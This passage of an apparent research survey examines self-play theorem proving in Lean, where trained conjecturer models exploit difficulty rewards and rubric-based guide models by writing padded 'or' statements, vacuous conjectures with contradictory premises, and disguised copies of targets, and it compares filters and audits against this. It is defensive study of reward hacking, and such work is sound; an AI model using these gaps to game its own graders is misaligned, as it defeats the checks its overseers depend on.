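The average reward is now 0.49, nearly five times as much, and 15 statements in 16 have a proof. If the conjecturer joins the same four clauses with "and", all four must be true, which happens one time in 16, and the average reward falls to about 0.04. Joining clauses with "and" increases the reward only when the conjecturer already knows that they are true.

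This calculation leaves out the rule against the easiest 30 per cent, and a real prover doesn't choose clauses at random. But it fits both the spread of "or" and the larger supply of solvable statements that Bailey and colleagues observed. It also suggests why the prover learned so little from the extra statements. They give it practice in telling a true clause from a decoy, and most targets don't contain decoys.

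STP's length ratio would probably have caught many of these statements at first. Adding five clauses to a statement doesn't lengthen the proof of the original clause, apart from a few words to select it. If a 50-character clause has a 200-character proof, its ratio is 4. With five decoys of the same length, the ratio drops below 1. But once four in five conjectures have this form, the relative cut can no longer remove them all. Bailey and colleagues ran STP's released code on their targets, and SGS overtook it after about a million generations. That comparison is weak evidence about the filter, because the two systems also choose seeds and train provers differently.

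### Scoring four statements with the guide's rubric

The guide gives each conjecture three ratings.

- Relevance runs from 0 to 5. A 1 means unrelated to the target, a 2 means from the same area of mathematics, a 3 possibly useful, a 4 directly useful, and a 5 means that proving the conjecture would make the target dramatically easier. A 0 is for statements that are both unrelated and trivial, and for copies of the target, including renamed ones.
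- Complexity runs from 0, for a single clear claim, to 4. Two or three related claims joined by "and" get a 1. Closely related alternatives get a 2. Several unrelated clauses joined by "or" get a 3 or a 4, depending on how many there are.
- Redundancy is 1 if the statement has premises that aren't needed to prove the conclusion, and 0 otherwise.

The score is

G = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

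except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it 0. The "max" never changes anything, because the three terms can't add up to less than 0 once the two highest complexity ratings are out.

Take this as the unsolved target:

```
theorem target (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) (hc : 0 ≤ c) :
    8*a*b*c ≤ (a + b)*(b + c)*(c + a)
```

One possible conjecture is an exact copy of it. Here are three others:

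```
theorem useful (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) :
    4*a*b*c ≤ a*(b + c)^2

theorem vacuous (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (h : a*(b - c)^2 < 0) :
    8*a*b*c ≤ (a + b)*(b + c)*(c + a)

theorem alternatives (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) (hc : 0 ≤ c) :
    a^2 = b + 7 ∨ 8*a*b*c ≤ (a + b)*(b + c)*(c + a) ∨ c < a*b - 3
```

The lemma `useful` deserves its name. If a, b and c take turns in the leading position, the three resulting inequalities add up to

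12abc ≤ a(b + c)² + b(c + a)² + c(a + b)².

The right-hand side equals (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) + 4abc, so subtracting 4abc from both sides gives the target. A fair rating for relevance is 5.

| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | G | Reward if s = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `useful` | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7.00 |
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.63 |
| `vacuous` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.25 |
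| `alternatives` | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These ratings were assigned by hand, and the guide model might give different ones, though the rule for `alternatives` leaves little room for doubt. The middle clause of `alternatives` is highly relevant, but the complexity rating still reduces the whole score to zero.

The copy still gets 3 points out of 8. Its relevance is 0, as the rubric requires, but it has the target's tidy form, and the formula adds points for form regardless of relevance. If the prover solves `useful` in six of eight attempts, that lemma earns 8 × 2/8 = 2. The copy earns more than that if the prover solves it once in eight attempts. Multiplying by relevance instead of adding it would have given every copy zero. This flaw matters less in SGS than it would elsewhere, because the seeds are unsolved targets and a copy of one rarely earns any solve-rate reward.

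The vacuous statement is a bigger gap in the rubric. Its premises contradict each other, because a non-negative number times a square can't be negative. But neither is redundant in the rubric's sense, since the conclusion can't be proved without both. With only `ha`, a = 10, b = 0 and c = −1 is a counterexample, and with only `h`, a = −1, b = 10 and c = 0 is one. This kind of contradiction depends on all its premises, so a guide that applies the definition literally finds no redundancy to penalize.

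The rubric doesn't mention contradictory premises. A relevance rating of 3 assumes that the guide fails to detect the contradiction and recognizes the target's conclusion under different assumptions. If the guide detected the contradiction, it could rate the relevance 0, but the score would still be 3. With the rating of 3 and one success in eight attempts, `vacuous` earns 5.25, more than the 4 that `useful` earns when the prover solves it half of the time. Bailey and colleagues measured alternatives and length but did not look for contradictions, so their measurements don't show whether SGS's conjecturer ever wrote such statements.

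The rubric's shape comes from a long trial run. The researchers read the conjectures as the run went along, noted their faults and told the guide to mark conjectures down for them, until a fairly simple set of criteria remained. This is a sensible way to build a filter, but it means the guide's success at keeping out alternatives is partly built in, since its complexity scale describes them almost exactly. A conjecturer that started from another model or another set of targets might produce conjectures with a fault that nobody saw in the trial run, and the rubric would not cover it.

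### How much did the padding cost?

Solving more of the targets is a better test of the guide, because the rubric doesn't measure that. To compare runs of different lengths, Bailey and colleagues fit a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of generations, R₀ is the share of targets solved at the start, and A is the share the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid is the number of generations at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply it climbs. The fitted A was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 targets.

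That gap is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, A had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If two fitted values each have an error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 (1.1 × √2), which is as large as the gap. These errors don't include variation between training runs. The guided run's lead at every point in training is better evidence than the fitted values, because it doesn't depend on extrapolation.

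Keeping the conjectures short can't explain all of that lead, because the guided run was already ahead when the conjecturer without a guide began producing long alternatives, at around 4 million generations. The relevance rating steers conjectures towards the targets from the first round, and this may have helped as much as keeping them short.

Self-play also kept most of its benefit despite the padding. Plain reinforcement learning had solved 1,977 targets, or 59.5 per cent, when its run ended, and its fitted final rate was about 7 per cent below that of SGS. If that means percentage points, the run without a guide kept more than three-quarters of SGS's improvement over plain reinforcement learning. It also did better than a run whose conjecturer received no training.

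The gain disappeared in a different experiment, where Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and also stopped showing the conjecturer any targets. Instead, the same general prompt asked each time for an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem from a random area of mathematics, not just an easy identity. The conjecturer learned to write many statements that were hard for the prover but solvable. These statements didn't help with the targets, and the run did no better than plain reinforcement learning.

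Two things changed at once, but the run with only the guide removed separates their effects. Most of the gain comes from showing the conjecturer a target, and the guide adds a smaller amount. The experiment also shows that an instruction has little effect compared with a reward. The conjecturer was prompted to write meaningful theorems, but its reward depended on the solve rate.

Showing the conjecturer a target protected it even though it was writing mostly padded alternatives by the end. One possible reason is that a padded statement built around a target still contains mathematics from the target's area, so the prover gets some relevant practice when it proves the true clause. Another is that the collapse came about halfway through a run of some 8 million generations, after the prover had already learned from the earlier, more ordinary conjectures. In that case the gap would widen in a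 longer run, and a curve fitted to the existing data could underestimate it.

There is some evidence that the guided conjectures helped the prover solve the targets they were generated for. Bailey and colleagues took the last 300 targets that SGS solved and divided the time before each solution into ten equal parts. The prover trained on a target's conjectures more often as it got closer to solving that target. Useful stepping stones would produce this pattern, but so would a prover that simply improved over time and therefore solved more of the conjectures later.

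Copying did similarly little harm in *CompassPlay*, probably because the prover keeps practising on the unsolved targets in both systems. A padded conjecture still wastes computation, since it takes up eight attempts that could have gone to a target or a better lemma.

### Counting proof ideas instead of theorems

Another response is to reward the whole collection of conjectures for its variety. Chen and Li developed a theory of this approach, citing the experience of STP and of Poesia and colleagues as their reason. Their conjecturer moves through a network from known theorems to neighbours of about the same difficulty, and the prover learns from what the conjecturer finds. If the network is well enough connected, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

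Chen and Li point out that this number can be misleading because it can grow through closely related theorems that aren't fundamental, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They propose also counting every theorem within a few steps of one the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one's are all in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within reach.

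Their improved conjecturer looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. They prove that this helps in an idealized case, where the theorems form tight clusters with a few links between them. Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, all neighbours of one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of four other clusters. A conjecturer that chooses neighbours at random leaves its cluster on about 4 per cent of its moves (4 out of 103), while the improved one leaves on roughly 80 per cent.

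Nobody has trained a conjecturer this way. The method needs a list of each theorem's neighbours, and no one has such lists for Lean statements. Chen and Li do show that a trained model could estimate how similar two neighbours are. The method might also miss the kind of padding that Bailey and colleagues found. A theorem that the prover solves on 80 per cent of attempts may be too easy to count as a neighbour of the same theorem with two decoys, which it solves on 27 per cent. The method could then treat the padded version as new.

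## Where in the loop should a filter act, and can the conjecturer learn to pass it?

A filter can keep an empty conjecture out of the prover's training data or out of the conjecturer's. It can also leave the data unchanged and lower the conjecturer's reward. Most self-play systems filter what the conjecturer learns from. The prover usually trains on whatever it has proved, as long as the statement wasn't too easy.

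### What each system filters

In STP, Dong and Ma apply the lemma rule and the length ratio only when they choose examples for the conjecturer. The prover trains on correct proofs of any statement it solves less than half of the time. If the prover solves a long-winded conjecture in 4 of 32 attempts and the length ratio then removes it from the conjecturer's examples, the prover still trains on the four proofs.

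STP's reweighting also filters the conjecturer's data. For each unproved statement in the dataset, the program finds the most similar conjecture and adds to that conjecture's weight, so a conjecture that is never the closest match gets no weight. The program stops adding weight once a conjecture has about three times the average. This cap limits how much the conjecturer can learn from one empty statement, but not from many variants of it.

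In SGS, the guide changes only the conjecturer's reward. The prover trains on every correct proof of a statement with a solve rate of at most one half, whatever the guide's score. The guide gives the theorem `alternatives` from the previous section a score of zero, but if the prover solved the theorem in four of eight attempts, it would still train on all four proofs. Similarly, the novelty factor in *CompassPlay*, which uses Lean, affects only the conjecturer.

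Xin and colleagues filter statements before any proof search, as do Onda and colleagues. This keeps the rejected statements out of later training and avoids proof attempts on them. SGS could do this too, because its guide reads only the conjecture and its target. The program could discard the most convoluted conjectures before the prover makes eight attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues did not test this version.

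Filtering only the prover's data would work badly. In the SGS run without a guide, removing every conjecture with "or" in its conclusion would eventually have left the prover with less than a fifth of the conjectures, and the conjecturer would still have earned reward for the ones removed.

### Why a zero reward isn't a penalty

SGS and STP don't reinforce a conjecturer for writing an empty statement, but they don't punish it either. SGS trains its conjecturer with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward, so a sample with zero reward doesn't change the conjecturer.

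Take a conjecturer that can write only two statements, a useful lemma L and a vacuous statement V. It keeps a score for each, z(L) and z(V), and writes V with probability

π(V) = e^z(V) / (e^z(L) + e^z(V)).

After the program writes a statement x and receives reward r, it raises the score of x by η r (1 − π(x)), where η is the step size, and lowers the other score by the same amount. Suppose both statements start with a probability of 50 per cent, η is 1, and L earns a reward of 1. The table gives the probability of V after one sample.

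| Treatment of V | After writing V | After writing L |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 50% | 27% |
| Reward of 0, with a baseline of 1/2 | 38% | 38% |
| Penalty of −1 | 27% | 27% |

With a zero reward, V becomes less likely only when the conjecturer writes L. A baseline is a number, often the average reward, that the program subtracts from every reward. Here it turns V's zero into −1/2, so writing V directly lowers V's probability, but the update for L becomes weaker. Averaged over the two cases, the baseline makes almost no difference, while the penalty has a larger effect because it doubles the gap between the two rewards.

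Neither SGS nor STP subtracts a baseline. SGS rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1, and STP trains the conjecturer to imitate the conjectures it keeps, so discarded conjectures have no effect. SGS gives negative rewards only for excessive length. An output that fills more than 80 per cent of the context window gets a reward between 0 and −1.

SGS also generates only one conjecture per unsolved target in each round. If that conjecture earns zero, the round contains no better statement about the same target to reinforce. The conjecturer has to carry over what it learns from other targets, through the parameters that all its outputs share. This was apparently enough to keep the share of "or" conclusions close to that of the targets. But the guide was used from the start, when such conclusions were still rare. If V in the example already had a probability of 99 per cent, all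 eight samples would be V about 92 per cent of the time, and in those cases zero rewards would change nothing.

The two versions of *CompassPlay* differ in how they handle tasks that the solver always or never solves. The coding version gives the proposer a fixed penalty for them, while the Lean version only drops them from the conjecturer's batch.

Penalizing flagged statements makes a filter's false alarms more harmful. Mei and Douglas made their checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one. With zero reward, a false alarm wastes one good lemma, but with a penalty the conjecturer also learns to avoid similar lemmas. A penalty is safest when the kernel has certified the fault, for example by accepting a proof of `False` from the hypotheses. Penalizing every unproved conjecture would be riskier, since the conjecturer could avoid the penalty by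 writing easier statements.

### Filtering data or improving the reward: an experiment with programs

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of training data matters more for stability than the design of the reward. In their experiments, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is both the proposer, which writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicts what the program will print.

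They varied the "gate" that decides which tasks enter the training pool, the solver's reward and the proposer's reward. When the gate is on, it admits a program only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward is either "grounded", so that it depends on the program's real output, or based on agreement, so that an answer earns more if it matches more of the solver's 16 answers to the same task. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate measured against either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.

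They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program gives exactly one integer. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on test problems.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
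| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When the reward depended on the real output, the pool filled with programs whose output varied, for example with the order in which Python stored a set, and the reward then gave the solver little useful information.

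Surprisingly, among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer.

Using the agreement reward and claimed outputs, Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failing programs through the gate. Admitting 5 per cent of them barely changed accuracy, from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Accuracy was 65.1 per cent when they admitted 20 per cent, but only 0.4 when they admitted 40 per cent. In another run they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 per cent. At step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, against 68.6 with a strict gate throughout. Oddly, admitting 5 per cent late reduced accuracy much more than doing so from the beginning, and the results may vary a good deal between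 runs.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability with any of the rewards they tried, and that no reward is enough without it. The small language is an exception to the second claim, since the two ungated runs with a real-output reward didn't collapse there. They explain that programs in this language can't have ambiguous outputs, so the language already rules out what the gate would reject.

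Lean does much the same job. The compiler rejects ill-formed statements, and the prover's reward depends on a proof check that it can't influence by agreeing with itself. A Lean loop is therefore closest to the small-language setup with no gate and a real-output reward, where accuracy stayed near its starting level. A gate of this kind tests validity, not content, so it would pass an empty conjecture just as it would pass a program that always prints 0.

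These experiments therefore don't settle whether a filter for content should act on the data or on the reward. SGS is better evidence for Lean, and in that work changing only the conjecturer's reward was enough to prevent the drift into long alternatives. Pu and colleagues suggest that a system could use both their gate and the guide.

### Leaving the conjecturer untrained

A conjecturer that receives no reward can't learn to exploit one. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses such a conjecturer for its hardest problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the method test-time reinforcement learning because the prover trains again for each new target.

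A Gemini language model first writes variants of the target, such as simplifications, generalizations and possible lemmas. Its prompt includes examples from a set of 791 problems paired with variants. A separate program makes more variants by systematically changing the target's hypotheses and goals. Promising variants become the starting points for others, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants per target, and the prover trains on them along with the target.

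AlphaProof's variants only have to be valid Lean and not duplicates, so vacuous and trivial ones can get in. A scheduling program, the matchmaker, limits how much computation they use. It lowers the priority of statements that the prover has proved several times in a row or has repeatedly failed to settle. It also chooses at random whether the prover should try to prove or disprove each statement, and drops those that the prover disproves. To disprove a statement, the prover has to prove the negation of the whole statement, including its hypotheses. A vacuous statement is true as a whole, so AlphaProof can't disprove it, whereas the prover in Xin and colleagues' search could "disprove" such a statement.

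If the contradiction is easy to find, the prover soon proves the statement reliably and the matchmaker moves on to others. If the prover finds it only sometimes, the matchmaker classes the statement as highly interesting, which is the same weakness a difficulty reward has. But here Gemini doesn't learn to write more such statements. Near copies are still favoured, because close textual resemblance to the target is used as one sign of a promising variant.

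AlphaProof solved 43.7 per cent of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. It solved 58.3 per cent with 500 TPU-days of test-time training per problem. Its score on a test set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates rose from 39.4 to 56.1 per cent. The training used about a thousand times as much computation as the search, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of the variants.

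Bailey and colleagues tested an untrained conjecturer more directly by freezing the one in SGS and training only the prover. This run solved more targets than plain reinforcement learning, but fewer than SGS with or without the guide. The number of conjectures suitable for training fell over time, as the prover learned to prove the kinds of statement the frozen conjecturer wrote. When no suitable conjectures remain, the method becomes plain reinforcement learning. Even the conjecturer that drifted into long alternatives was more useful than the frozen one, so on these targets a shortage of suitable problems seems to have done more harm than padding.

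The comparison probably understates what an untrained conjecturer can do. At the start of training, the 7-billion-parameter conjecturer in SGS wrote a statement in a usable format only 51.5 per cent of the time. Training raised this rate, but the frozen conjecturer presumably stayed at about half. It also wrote at most one statement per target in each round, whereas AlphaProof starts with hundreds of thousands. A stronger model that wrote more variants might take much longer to run out.

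Training the conjecturer doesn't guarantee a lasting supply of usable tasks either. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictly gated run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs qualified for the pool. Pu and colleagues blame the requirement that tasks have a suitable difficulty more than the gate, and recommend adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Does a fixed filter become the next target?

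When a filter affects the conjecturer's reward, training favours every kind of statement that passes it, including the empty ones it misses. Dropping rejected statements from the conjecturer's training data has the same effect, since a dropped statement and one with zero reward both contribute nothing. A filter that acts only on the prover's data does not have this effect, because passing it does not increase the conjecturer's reward.

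The test that tries to prove `False` from the hypotheses shows how this could work. Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at a conjecture and eight more at `False`, and the conjecturer earns nothing if any of the second eight succeeds. Suppose also that each attempt finds the contradiction with probability p, whichever the goal. A vacuous conjecture then earns on average

(1 − p)⁸ × [1 − p − (1 − p)⁸].

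The first factor is the chance that the filter misses the contradiction, and the second is the expected difficulty reward from before. The filter lowers the maximum expected reward from 0.65 to 0.21 and moves it from p ≈ 0.26 to p ≈ 0.08. With 32 attempts at `False`, the maximum is 0.07, at p ≈ 0.03.

The conjecturer can best get around the filter by making its contradictions harder to detect. But the filter also makes contradictory conjectures earn less than honest ones. In the earlier example where half of the honest conjectures were false, an honest attempt earned 0.33 on average, more than a vacuous one can earn under either version of the filter. A filter can therefore change what the conjecturer learns even if it misses many vacuous conjectures.

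The evidence from trained conjecturers is limited and mostly reassuring. In *CompassPlay*, the text measure behind the novelty factor missed most of the near copies that the audit found. Under the plain difficulty reward, 2.45 per cent of conjectures were near copies, and the measure missed at least three-quarters of those too, although that reward gave the conjecturer no reason to disguise them. The conjecturer may therefore change names routinely, rather than to evade the measure.

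In SGS, the guide's average score started high and stayed high, while the part of the reward that depends on the solve rate rose. The conjecturer therefore seems to have learned mainly to adjust difficulty. But a high score could also mean that the guide rates bad conjectures well. Bailey and colleagues checked for alternatives and long conclusions, but the guide's rubric already penalizes needless complexity of that kind. Testing for contradictory hypotheses, which the rubric doesn't mention, would better show whether the conjecturer had learned to get past the guide.

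A language model used as a judge can be a weak point. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that during self-play training on grade-school mathematics problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the trained model's accuracy stayed near 20 per cent.

Bailey and colleagues would like a guide that learns. They think a fixed guide is probably insufficient for the hardest problems because what makes a good stepping stone will change during training, not because they expect the conjecturer to learn to exploit it. They suggest training the guide on the history of the run, for example by scoring conjectures highly if they quickly lead to a solution of their target.

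Such marks would be harder to exploit than a written rubric, since they depend on Lean accepting a proof of the target. They would be noisy, because the prover may solve a target soon after practising on an unrelated conjecture. They would also favour lightly disguised copies of the target, since a prover that can prove the copy can usually prove the target.

A simpler precaution is to keep one test out of the reward and use it only for audits, as *CompassPlay* did with standardized names. If the audit finds more empty statements over time but the filter in the reward does not, the conjecturer is probably learning to get past the filter.

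### Which filters catch which kinds of emptiness?

The table below compares the main filters. "Catches" means that a filter finds most plain examples of a kind of empty conjecture but may miss well-disguised ones, and "partly" means that it also misses many plain ones. The ratings are judgements based on how the filters work and on the results described so far, because the published tests used different sets of statements. No filter in the table is designed for statements that are true only because of Lean's default values, although `simp` proves some of them.

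| Filter | Vacuous | Trivial | Restated | Padded | Cost | Risk to good statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-rate cut-off | Partly | Partly | Partly | Misses | None beyond the usual attempts | Drops useful lemmas that the prover finds easy |
| Proof of `False` | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Several more proof attempts | Very low, mainly theorems that something is impossible |
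| Opaque goal | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | One compilation per proof | Very low, for the same reason |
| `rfl`, `simp` or `aesop` | Partly | Partly | Misses | Misses | A short run of each tactic | Moderate, since many useful lemmas have short proofs |
| Library search with `exact?` | Misses | Catches | Partly | Misses | One search per statement | Moderate, since some special cases are good practice |
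| Text comparison with the seed | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Almost none | Low for exact matches, higher for overlap scores |
| Limited proofs between seed and conjecture | Misses | Misses | Partly | Partly | From seconds to minutes per pair | Low, but higher when both statements are easy |
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Almost none | Always drops a fifth, even if all are good |
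| Guide with the SGS rubric | Misses | Partly | Partly | Catches | One call to a 7-billion-parameter model | Unknown |
| Inspection by a large model | Catches | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | About 3.6 cents per statement with GPT-5.5 | Flagged 8 to 18 per cent of correct translations |
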